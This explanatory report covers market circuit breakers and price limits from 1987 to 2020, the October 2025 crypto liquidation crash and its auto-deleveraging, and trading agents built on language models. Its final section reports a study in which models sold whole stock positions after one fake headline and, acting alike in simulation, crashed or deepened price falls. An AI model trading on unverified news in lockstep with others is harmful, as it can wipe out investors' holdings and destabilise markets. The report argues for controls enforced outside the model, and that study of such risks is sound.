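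The percentages for 1988 and 1997 are the point thresholds converted at the Dow's level when the rules began. As the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points, only 4.54%, stopped trading for the first time under these rules. Trading resumed half an hour later, but the Dow lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day.

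SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were too low. The Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998 and set them much higher.

By 2010 the first threshold was too high to help, as the Dow's fall on 6 May stopped just short of the required 10%. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendments No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2012) explains that this threshold did not apply from 2:30 p.m. onwards, so even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after the mutual fund started its selling program at 2:32.

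### The first repairs

Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC and the exchanges proposed trading halts for individual stocks. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved by more than 10% in five minutes, every US exchange would stop trading it for five minutes, according to PBS NewsHour's *Market-Wide 'Circuit Breaker' Rules Proposed to Prevent Crashes* (2010). The SEC approved the halts on 10 June in its *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses* (2010), and the exchanges later extended them to almost all listed stocks.

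Halting a share on all exchanges at once addressed one suspected problem from 6 May, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges kept trading them. CFTC and SEC staff also expected a pause to give all buyers and sellers, "both manual and automated", time to respond.

These halts reacted to trades that had already happened, so a single mistaken trade could trigger one. If someone mistyped an order and sold a few shares of a $50 company at $44, the 12% drop would stop trading in the stock everywhere for five minutes, even though the company was fine and there were plenty of buyers at $50. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* gives this risk as the reason for replacing the halts.

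New quoting standards for market makers effectively prohibited stub quotes, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*. A market maker could no longer satisfy its duty to quote by bidding one cent for a $40 share. The ban removes absurd prices but adds little depth, since a market maker can meet a quoting standard with a bid for only a few shares.

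Staff also wanted more consistent and predictable procedures for cancelling trades, because firms on 6 May did not know which of their purchases would stand. Preventing trades at extreme prices leaves fewer trades to cancel, and the exchanges took this approach next.

### Limit up-limit down on a $50 share

The exchanges filed a plan called limit up-limit down in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012. It sets a band of permitted prices for each share and moves the band as the share trades. For a $50 share it works like this:

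1. **Reference price.** The processors that combine data from all exchanges average the eligible trades of the previous five minutes, according to the Federal Register (2014). Here the average is $50.
2. **Band.** For large companies' shares above $3, the band extends 5% either way, so trades may take place between $47.50 and $52.50. For smaller companies it extends 10%, from $45 to $55. These percentages come from Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*.
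3. **Limit state.** Heavy selling pushes the lowest offer in a large company's shares down to $47.50. Sellers cannot go lower, and a 15-second clock starts.
4. **Trading pause.** If buyers take every share on offer at $47.50 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.
5. **Reopening.** The main exchange restarts trading with an auction.

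The mistyped sale at $44 could not execute under this system, so it would not stop anyone else from trading. Had the system existed in 2010, it would also have blocked a sale of Accenture at one cent. If the share had been at $40, a 5% band would have blocked any sale below $38.

Buyers can disappear without triggering a pause. Suppose the highest bid for the $50 share drops to $46, while the lowest offer stays at $48. According to the LULD Plan website, the processors mark the bid as unexecutable. But the share isn't in a limit state, because no seller is offering it at $47.50. Trading officially stays open, although nobody can sell at the best bid.

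The band also doesn't stop a slow fall. Suppose the share drops steadily from $50 by 50 cents a minute and trades arrive evenly. After 20 minutes the price is $40, a loss of 20%. But the average over the last five minutes is $41.25, which puts the lower limit at about $39.19, so the share is still inside the band. A steadily falling share reaches the limit only if it loses roughly 2% a minute.

This is a reasonable choice if the aim is to catch sudden gaps in the order book, because buyers have time to respond when a price falls over 20 minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker covers longer declines, since it measures them from the previous day's close.

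### Whether today's threshold would have stopped the Flash Crash

The market-wide rules approved in 2012 halt all US share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index is down 7%, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts can each occur only once a day and cannot begin at or after 3:25 p.m. The exchanges chose the S&P 500 partly because the E-mini and SPY also track it, which makes it easier to coordinate with trading in those products.

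The S&P 500 would have reached the 7% threshold on 6 May 2010. It was down 4.35% at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58% at its low between 2:45 and 2:47, according to preliminary SEC data. E-mini futures were down 4.43% at 2:40 and lost about another 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, so they were down roughly 7% at about 2:44. The index probably crossed the threshold within about a minute of that.

A halt at 2:45 p.m. would have prevented the worst trades in individual stocks, since Procter & Gamble and Accenture did not reach their lows until after 2:47. It would have done little for the E-mini, which had already suffered most of its losses and was about to pause for five seconds anyway. Stock trading would have resumed at around 3:00. The market had actually recovered to a loss of 4.9% by then without a halt, and nobody can know whether the reopening auctions would have produced similar prices.

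The limits on single shares might also have delayed a market-wide halt. An index is calculated from its members' latest prices, and a paused share's price doesn't move. Suppose shares making up 30% of the index are paused after falling 5%, while the rest are down 7.5%. The index is then down 6.75%, so the market stays open, although it would have halted if every share had fallen 7.5%.

SIFMA, a securities industry association, raised this problem and proposed another trigger, based on how many of the index's shares were halted or at their limits. The New York exchanges' parent company replied that it was too early to choose a suitable number, and the SEC then approved the rules without that trigger.

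### 24 August 2015: pauses in funds and late openings in shares

Worries about China's economy had pushed prices down before US share trading opened on Monday, 24 August 2015. SPY was more than 5% below Friday's close, and the E-mini had fallen by its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

Limit up-limit down then produced 1,278 trading halts in one day. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes them all to 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs. An SEC official said such products accounted for more than 80% of the halts, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. Either way, these products halted more than three times each on average, so one pause was often not enough.

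On August 24, 2015, as in 2010, ETFs suffered the most, and arbitrage again failed to keep their prices near the value of the shares they owned. About 19% of all ETFs fell by 20% or more, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange.

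A pause that protects trading in one security makes another harder to price. Suppose an ETF trades at $40, and the shares it holds were worth $50 on Friday. Half of them have opened, down 6%. If the other half open at a similar loss, the ETF is worth $47 and is a bargain at $40. But an arbitrageur who buys it can hedge by selling only the half that is trading, and must bear the risk on the rest. If the ETF itself then pauses, the arbitrageur can't sell that either.

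Late openings in New York can't explain all of the volatility. InvestmentNews notes that the ETF tracking the Nasdaq-100, an index of only Nasdaq-listed companies, was also extremely volatile.

Most halts occurred in securities that had no trade in the opening auction, according to an analysis by the exchanges that the SEC cites. Each price band is centred on a reference price, which is hard to set well for a security that hasn't traded. The exchanges amended the plan in July 2016 and again in February 2020. The 2020 amendment changed which price is used for securities without an opening trade and ended the doubling of the bands in the first 15 minutes of the day, according to Markets Media's *Short Take Limit Up Limit Down for Life*.

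### China in January 2016 and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and suspended it a week later. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January.

The thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When Chinese trading resumed after a 5% fall, investors knew that a small further drop would stop them from selling until the next day, which gave them a reason to sell at once. The US had made a similar mistake in 1997. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, many people thought that the small gap between the two thresholds, and the threat of closing for the day, may have added to the selling after the first halt.

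Economists call this the magnet effect, because a threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Suppose a fund must raise $10 million by the end of the day and the index is half a percentage point above a threshold. The fund could normally wait an hour for a better price, but a halt might leave it unable to sell, so it sells now. If many funds do the same, their sales cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Buyers have an incentive to wait, since they may expect lower prices after trading reopens.

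*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect by comparing a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. As the price approaches the threshold, it becomes much more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. Trading also surges, and the risk of a large fall increases. According to MIT Sloan, the circuit breaker also generally lowers prices before any halt.

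In the model, whether a halt harms or helps investors depends on why they are selling, which a circuit breaker cannot detect. In the earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), investors trade to share risk, as when someone with too many shares sells some to an investor who can better afford a loss. A halt blocks this useful trade. A later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), adds irrational speculation. If much of the trading is speculation of this kind, a halt can leave investors better off.

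The evidence from China fits the magnet effect, but it comes from only two days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and did not stabilise the market. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

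One proposed remedy is to trigger halts at a set level of volatility instead of a set price. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a volatility trigger causes less of this trouble because traders would find it harder to judge how close the market was to the limit. But the rule would also be harder to understand in a crisis.

### The four US halts of March 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic was the first real test of the US market-wide rules. When it reached Western economies, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days within a week and a half, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

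| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt (Eastern) | Lowest level that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt. That doesn't mean the halts failed, because a halt isn't meant to keep prices from reflecting bad news. In 2010 prices returned to roughly where they had been, which suggests that a temporary shortage of buyers had pushed them too low, but in March 2020 investors had good reason to think companies were worth less than the day before.

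The working group looked instead at whether trading became more orderly. Offered prices fluctuated less after the reopening auctions, and volatility settled at a level similar to other days in that turbulent spring. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as the opening auctions of January 2020. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

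Other research was broadly favourable, but its results were more mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts increased volatility and the gap between bids and offers immediately after trading resumed, but also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reported that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts. The federation represents the exchanges that run circuit breakers, so its endorsement carries less weight than an independent one.

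The economist Chen was more doubtful. In the MIT Sloan article, he asked whether it had been necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock".

The working group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It reasoned that the index had kept falling after the halts at 7% and then stopped short of 13%, so prices did not seem drawn to either level. On 11 March the index had fallen 6.07% without reaching 7%.

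This is weak evidence against a magnet effect, which concerns what happens before a halt. Three of the four halts occurred within six minutes of the opening, after prices had fallen overnight, so share traders hardly had time to see a threshold approaching. The exception was 18 March, when the index declined gradually over about two hours before reaching 7%. A 15-minute halt is also much less frightening than being locked in until the next day, as in China. The US equivalent is the 20% threshold, which the index has never reached under these rules, so the group drew no conclusion about it.

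The halts were also poorly coordinated with the futures market. Automatic messages went out to stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options series. CME, where the E-mini trades, did not subscribe to these messages, so its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts in the meantime. That is a small number, but the final part of the E-mini's collapse in 2010 took only half a second and 1,100 contracts.

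In October 2020, CME also widened the E-mini's overnight limit from 5% to 7%. The contract had reached the old limit before three of the March halts, so its price could not reflect how far investors expected shares to fall. CME also arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, to give share traders a current price to consult. This addresses a problem similar to the one in sterling in 2016, when the pause in futures removed a price that currency traders relied on.

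All four of these halts followed serious news, as did a halt in Japanese index futures on 7 April 2025, when new US tariffs set off a sell-off across Asia. The 7% rule has therefore not yet been tested in the kind of event the exchanges redesigned it for, a sudden collapse with no news to explain it.

### What the evidence can separate

To measure the effect of a halt, researchers need to know what prices would have done without it. This is hard to estimate because halts occur only when prices are already moving sharply. If a share's order book empties shortly before a pause, traders may have withdrawn because they expected the pause or only because the price was falling.

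In tests described in a document published by the SEC, the consulting firm Cornerstone tried to determine whether limit up-limit down itself reduces liquidity. It compared limit states with other large price moves and found that liquidity deteriorated by a similar amount in both. Liquidity might have deteriorated just as much without the rule, but the comparison can't rule out the magnet effect, in which traders withdraw because they expect the rule to take effect.

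A market that steadies after a halt might have steadied anyway, because prices often reverse after a sharp move. Treasury prices did so in 2014 without a halt.

There are too few large declines to compare days when the S&P 500's fall just reached the 7% that triggers a halt with days when it just missed. The index fell by 6% or more on only five days between the introduction of limit up-limit down and the working group's report. Trading was halted on four of them, and all five were within the same ten days of March 2020. Even with more near misses, the comparison would be imperfect, because traders on the near-miss days also knew that a halt was close.

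The model by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers can remove the circuit breaker and leave everything else unchanged, but its results depend on their assumptions about how investors behave. Overall, the evidence supports the modest claims that short halts have not prevented US markets from reopening in good order and that a badly spaced pair of thresholds probably made selling worse in China. Nobody has shown how much of any recovery a halt produced.

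### What a halt depends on

A market-wide circuit breaker needs a reference price that everyone accepts and that stays reliable in a crisis. The working group preferred the S&P 500 to the E-mini or SPY, because a temporary shortage of buyers in one product could trigger a halt by mistake. But the index depends on the prices of its member stocks, and on 16 March 2020 it fell by 7% within about a second of the opening, before the vast majority of those stocks had completed their opening auctions. A single commercial company calculates the index, so the group also recommended a second, independent calculation in case the first one fails.

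A halt on one exchange sends sellers to any other where they can still trade, so an effective halt needs authority over every venue. US share exchanges can stop together because they follow common rules under one regulator and receive the same messages, but coordination with futures depended on a telephone call. No authority could have stopped all the currency trading platforms in 2016.

For most investors, 15 minutes without trading is an inconvenience, but it can be costly for someone who has borrowed to buy shares or sold options and needs to trade as prices move. Late in the day, a halt could also disrupt the 4:00 p.m. close, so the exchanges do not allow 15-minute halts from 3:25. CME Group and two industry associations warned the SEC that this could leave the market exposed to a severe late fall. If the fund had started its program at 3:32 instead of 2:32 and prices had behaved in the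 same way, the S&P 500 would have been down 7% at about 3:45. Today's rules would have let trading continue, with the price bands on large companies' shares at twice their normal width.

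## The crypto crash of October 2025: automatic selling without a common halt

US share exchanges can all halt trading together, but exchanges for cryptocurrencies, which are digital tokens such as bitcoin, have no common halt. They are open day and night, and their rules differ. When prices collapsed on 10 October 2025, no authority could stop trading on all of them. Bitcoin lost more than a tenth of its value in about half an hour, and a few smaller tokens briefly lost almost all of theirs.

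### From a tariff announcement to the lowest prices

President Trump posted about trade with China at 4:50 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, when traditional markets were closed, according to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025) reports that he said he would impose an additional 100% tariff and export controls on software. Anyone who wanted to reduce risk that evening could sell crypto immediately but would have had to wait until Monday to sell on the regular share market, which may have increased crypto selling.

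| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Trump's post appears. |
| 21:16 | Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, starts closing customers' winning positions. |
| 21:18 to 21:51 | Binance, the largest crypto exchange, has trouble moving customers' funds between accounts. |
| 21:20 to 21:21 | Prices reach their lowest point. |
| 21:36 to 22:15 | Binance misprices three tokens that customers use as collateral. |

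Binance reported its own times in a statement reprinted in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) and in a later report summarised in MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026). The time for Hyperliquid comes from *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), which uses that exchange's trading records.

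Estimates of bitcoin's fall differ mainly because they start from different prices. Bloomberg reports a drop of more than 12% after the post, while *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) gives 18% from the record high a few days earlier. ATOM, a smaller token, dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, according to The Defiant's *Who's Responsible for 10/10?*. Binance said that sell orders for such tokens had used up the recent bids and then matched old ones, some of which had been in the order book since 2019. Accenture's one-cent trades in 2010 happened in much the same way.

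As in 2010, market makers' programs automatically withdrew bids as prices moved. According to data from the research firm Kaiko, cited in MEXC's summary, most exchanges had almost no orders to trade against within 4% of bitcoin's price.

Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' positions within 24 hours, the most on record. This figure measures the size of the positions, not their owners' losses. If every position had been ten times its collateral, the collateral would have totaled about $1.9 billion. The $19 billion figure is uncertain. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes a record of each forced closure, so researchers without commercial data cannot follow the selling through the day. The study compares seven such episodes since 2022 and finds that the early-warning signals varied from one to another.

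### How a program closes a losing position

The most popular crypto derivative is the perpetual future, a bet on a token's price with no expiry date. The buyer gains if the price rises and the seller gains if it falls. Each puts up collateral worth only a fraction of the position. Some crypto exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the collateral, compared with around 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago, according to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025).

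The exchange pays winners with losers' money, so it needs to close a losing position before the collateral runs out. A program does this automatically, in a process called forced liquidation. The program acts for the exchange, not for the customer whose position it sells. The mutual fund's staff in 2010 could have cancelled their selling program, but a crypto trader can prevent a forced liquidation only by adding collateral in time.

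This example builds on one of Chitra's. A trader puts up $1,000 and buys 100 tokens at $100 each, a position of $10,000. The exchange will close the position if the price falls by 9%. A second trader has bought 100 tokens at $99 on the same terms. The order book contains bids for 60 tokens at $91, 40 at $90 and 100 at $87. For simplicity, the exchange judges positions by the latest price.

| | First trader | Second trader |
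|---|---|---|
| Collateral | $1,000 | $990 |
| Price at which the exchange closes the position | $91.00 | $90.09 |
| Price at which the collateral is used up | $90.00 | $89.10 |
| Average price the exchange gets | $90.60 | $87.00 |
| Loss | $940 | $1,200 |
| Collateral left | $60 | None, and $210 is missing |

When the price reaches $91, the program sells the first trader's 100 tokens, which uses up the bids at $91 and $90. The latest price is now $90, low enough for the program to sell the second trader's tokens too, although the second trader did nothing and no news arrived between the two sales. The best remaining bid is $87, so the second sale loses more than the collateral can cover.

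Liquidations resemble the stop-loss orders in the E-mini, except that they apply to every trader with borrowed exposure on a crypto exchange, whereas investors choose whether to place a stop-loss order. Liquidations can also spread between tokens without any arbitrageur. Many traders use one pool of collateral for several positions, as CoinGecko explains, so a loss on ATOM can force the sale of a bitcoin position even if it was doing no worse than other traders' bitcoin positions.

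### When the winners have to pay

Suppose a third trader had bet on a fall by selling 100 tokens at $99. At a price of $87 this trader has gained $1,200, but the second trader's collateral covers only $990 of that. The exchange normally pays the remaining $210 from a reserve, usually called an insurance fund.

If the fund is empty, the exchange resorts to auto-deleveraging, in which it closes winning positions on worse terms than the market price. The third trader receives $990 instead of $1,200 and no longer has a position. The loss falls on someone who predicted the price correctly and had enough collateral. Most exchanges decide whose position to close first by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage, a formula that BitMEX had introduced by 2016.

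Losing the position can matter more than losing the $210. Suppose the third trader is a market maker who also owns 100 tokens and sold the futures as a hedge. Once the exchange closes the futures position, the market maker's tokens are unhedged in a falling market. The prudent response is to sell them or stop bidding, and either makes the next liquidation more damaging.

According to Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*, BitMEX blamed this feedback loop for much of the harm. It reported that, unlike in earlier crashes, losses fell more heavily on professional market makers than on small traders. BitMEX competes with the exchanges it was criticising, though most of them use its formula.

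By Chitra's count, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in this way in 12 minutes. He estimates that the exchange took $45 million to $51.7 million more of winning traders' profits than it needed to cover the shortfall. A better formula could reduce that excess, but he proves that, in his model, no formula can keep an exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly at once.

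Ordinary futures markets have clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and share out the losses when a member firm defaults. Chitra notes that people generally manage this process and that courts can settle disputes afterwards. On some crypto exchanges, customers hold their own funds and can take them elsewhere, so the money often can't be recovered later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason a rule has to restore solvency during the crisis.

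### Collateral priced from one order book

A second problem arose at Binance after prices had begun to recover. Customers could use three unusual tokens as collateral: USDe, designed to be worth $1, and WBETH and BNSOL, which holders can redeem for the larger tokens ether and SOL. According to a notice from Binance (2025), the exchange calculated the value of WBETH and BNSOL entirely from its own trading. For WBETH, it gave a 20% weight to the price in a dollar-linked token and an 80% weight to the price in ether, converted at Binance's ether price. Using two prices gave little protection because buyers could disappear from both order books at once.

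WBETH fell as low as $431 on Binance, according to *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*, a blog post by the software vendor 1Token. Ether never went below $3,435 that day. Suppose a customer had borrowed $2,000 against one WBETH, which was redeemable for about one ether. At ether's lowest price, the loan would still have been safe. But a program that valued the collateral at $431 would have sold it, probably into the same empty order book, pushing WBETH's price down further for the next borrower.

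A buyer at $431 could have made about $3,000 by redeeming the token, so arbitrage should have closed the gap. Binance admits that internal transfers and redemptions were slow, and the Ethereum network, which traders use to move tokens between exchanges, was congested. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly said market makers could not move their holdings because Binance was so unstable, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. Binance maintains that its trading systems worked normally.

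The company already knew about the weakness in its pricing method. On 6 October it announced that it would value WBETH and BNSOL by what holders could redeem them for. The change took effect at 14:00 UTC on 11 October, about 16 hours after the two tokens collapsed.

Critics have blamed Binance for the whole crash, a claim its founder, Changpeng Zhao, calls "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). The order of events supports him on the main point. Binance says that prices reached their lowest at 21:20 and that the three tokens were mispriced only after 21:36, by which time about 75% of the day's liquidations had happened. Binance benefits from this timeline, but Hyperliquid's records also show the crisis there starting 20 minutes before the mispricing. The faulty valuation can't have caused the fall that preceded it, though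 it probably caused many of the later liquidations.

### What Binance paid and what stayed closed

Binance paid about $283 million to customers whose positions it had liquidated because of the three tokens. The Block reports that it covered only liquidations between 21:36 and 22:16 and paid the difference between the liquidation price and the market price at midnight UTC. For example, if Binance sold one WBETH at $500 and the midnight price was $3,800, the customer received $3,300.

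Two days later, Binance offered another $300 million to customers whose positions were forcibly liquidated and $100 million in low-interest loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). Binance did not accept responsibility for the crash. Protos' *Lawsuits are piling up against Binance over Oct. 10* describes lawsuits and arbitrations that followed in 2026.

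Positions stayed closed despite the compensation. Chitra describes closures by auto-deleveraging as irreversible, and a market maker whose hedge disappeared at 21:17 was unprotected for the next few minutes. In 2010 the share exchanges at least agreed on one rule for cancelling trades, whereas in 2025 Binance ran the market, held, valued and sold the collateral, and then decided who deserved compensation. BIS's *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (2026) warns that the largest crypto firms have grown far beyond trading and custody, and now sell products that closely resemble those of banks and brokers.

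### Comparison with markets that halted

| | E-mini, May 2010 | US shares, March 2020 | Bitcoin, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main news | None at the moment of collapse | Pandemic | Tariffs |
| Halt | Five seconds, on one exchange | 15 minutes, on all share exchanges | No common halt |
| Afterwards | Rose almost 4% in three minutes | Fell further after each halt | Regained about two-thirds of its fall by 15 October |

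The bitcoin figure assumes a fall from $122,000 to $102,000. AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025) puts the price at $115,000 five days later.

A halt at 21:15 might have let buyers return before the programs sold any more, and would have given customers time to add collateral. It would not necessarily have spared crypto traders the worst of the crash. The tariff news was real, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. Bitcoin also has no company earnings behind it, so it is harder for buyers to judge when the price has dropped too far.

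Leverage is a bigger obstacle to the comparison. An investor who has paid for shares in full still owns them after a halt, even if they reopen lower, but a leveraged position can lose more than its collateral. Suppose the invented token stops trading at $91 and reopens at $85. The first trader has then lost $1,500 on $1,000 of collateral, leaving a $500 debt for the winning traders to cover. Without the halt, the program closed the position with $60 of collateral left. The halt would help if buyers came back and the token reopened at $95.

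Traditional futures exchanges can tolerate a halt partly because they allow less leverage and are backed by clearing houses. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* lists both, along with circuit breakers, among the safeguards that crypto lacks. A halt by Binance alone might have made things worse elsewhere, as the pause in sterling futures may have done in 2016. A common halt would require exchanges in many countries to cooperate, and a fully decentralised exchange may have no operator with the power to stop trading. Chitra thinks even the emergency measures Hyperliquid took in earlier incidents would have been nearly impossible on such an exchange.

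Jenna Wright of LMAX Group, which operates trading venues, argues in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age* that the market broadly passed a stress test and avoided a systemic breakdown like that of 2022. By that measure, the automatic rules served their purpose, which is to keep exchanges solvent, by making some customers pay for other customers' losses.

Salman Banaei, a former CFTC official, has called for an investigation as rigorous as the one into the 2010 crash, according to Bitcoinist's *US SEC Allegedly Investigating Binance Over October 10 Liquidation Event*. Investigators would need Binance's unpublished liquidation records to work out how much of the selling was voluntary and how much came from the exchanges' own programs.

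## Trading agents built on language models

The programs that closed traders' positions in October 2025 applied fixed formulas to prices and collateral. A trading agent built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) can also read news and company reports and use them to decide what to buy or sell. No one specifies in advance how it will respond to a particular headline, but if many agents use the same model, they may all respond the same way.

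### How much firms let agents decide

UK financial firms use AI agents widely but give few of them broad autonomy. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% of the firms, or about two, reported agents with that much autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so many of the agents probably have nothing to do with trading.

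Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly.

Private investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster than professional firms. By September 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents, according to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much money the accounts hold or how often an agent trades without asking its owner. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents at brokerages, including whether the agents might herd.

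Requiring a person to approve each trade slows an agent down but doesn't make its advice independent of the advice other traders receive. If 50 fund managers ask the same model about the same profit warning, all 50 may receive advice to sell. If 40 of them approve the sale within ten minutes, the market receives 40 sell orders. The 2% figure therefore understates how much AI could already synchronise trading.

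### A fake headline and 400 agents

In the first step of a two-step experiment, Wang and Saxena gave each of three language models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) a position in one stock and recorded how it traded. All three sold the whole position after reading a single fake headline. They did the same after reading a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

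Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made the decisions they had recorded. They tried two kinds of shock:

- **False news.** With 400 agents in the market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run.
- **A large fall like that of 2010.** Without the agents, the price fell by 9.2%. With 400 agents whose model sells when prices drop, it fell by 17.3%. For a $50 share, that is the difference between a low of $45.40 and one of $41.35.

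The second result required no false information, but it did require a model that sells when prices are falling. Agents that held their shares would not have added to the selling, and agents that bought would have reduced the fall.

These agents decide only once every 240 seconds, whereas the fund's program in 2010 adjusted its sales every minute and high-frequency traders reacted within fractions of a second. Four minutes is long enough for a person to read a headline and sell a position. The damage came from the agents acting together, because each sold everything it had in one order and all the orders arrived in the same decision cycle.

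In a hypothetical market, 400 agents each hold 100 shares, and there are bids for 15,000 shares near the current price. In any cycle, each agent has a 10% chance of wanting to sell.

| How the agents decide | Shares for sale in a bad cycle | Can the bids absorb them? |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, selling whole positions | About 6,000 | Yes |
| All alike, selling whole positions | 40,000 | No |
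| All alike, selling a quarter at a time | 10,000 | Yes |
| Half alike, selling whole positions, while the rest do nothing | 20,000 | No |

In both of the first two rows, the agents try to sell an average of 4,000 shares per cycle. When they decide independently, about 40 sell in each cycle, and very rarely more than 60. When they decide alike, none sell in nine cycles out of ten, and all of them sell in the tenth. Someone who studied only one agent's trading record could not tell the two cases apart.

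Selling in smaller pieces helps more in this example than moving half the agents to another model, but the owner may get a worse price for the later pieces if the news turns out to be true.

The experiment does not show whether language models are worse than people in this respect. The Emulex hoax also fooled human traders in 2000. Comparing the two would require knowing what share of human traders sold on the false report, how much of their holdings they sold, and how close together in time they sold.

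Results from 400 simulated agents are also hard to extrapolate to Robinhood's 150,000 accounts, because real accounts hold different shares and their agents read different news. If 1% of those accounts each held $5,000 of the same small company's shares, together they would hold $7.5 million. Selling all of it at once could overwhelm the order book of a thinly traded share, but a sale of that size would barely affect the share price of a company as large as Procter & Gamble on a normal day.

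### Limits that do not depend on the model

Wang and Saxena's simulated market also included limit up-limit down, the American rule that pauses trading in an individual stock. The rule never paused trading in 300 runs with the fake headline.

A possible reason is that a pause normally begins only after a share has stayed at its price limit for 15 seconds. A single burst of selling every four minutes may end before then.

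Two other controls removed both effects across the 15 variations of the simulation that the researchers tried. One was an automatic halt that freezes an agent's orders without first querying the language model. The other was a hard limit on losses, enforced by separate software.

Keeping such controls outside the model helps because a model that has taken in a false headline can't be relied on to stop acting on it, and it also takes time to respond. A loss limit that works like a stop-loss order adds to the selling, as happened in the E-mini's final drop in 2010. A limit that blocks further orders avoids this, but it also keeps out bids from any blocked agents that were about to buy.

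Researchers who publish trading agents have paid little attention to these controls. Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs, and none of the papers describes a halt that bypasses the language model. Seven of the designs have released code, but none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model.

This is weaker evidence about agents that trade real money. None of the seven releases includes the code that sends orders to a broker, so anyone who wants to trade with one has to write that code and could add limits at the same time. Commercial products may already have limits. But the most popular of the academic designs has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, so its omissions could spread. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which found that 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for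 reporting their failures. Even having a control may not help if it cannot stop trades, as with Knight Capital's limit in 2012, which could not block orders.

### Ten forecasters who are worth 1.4

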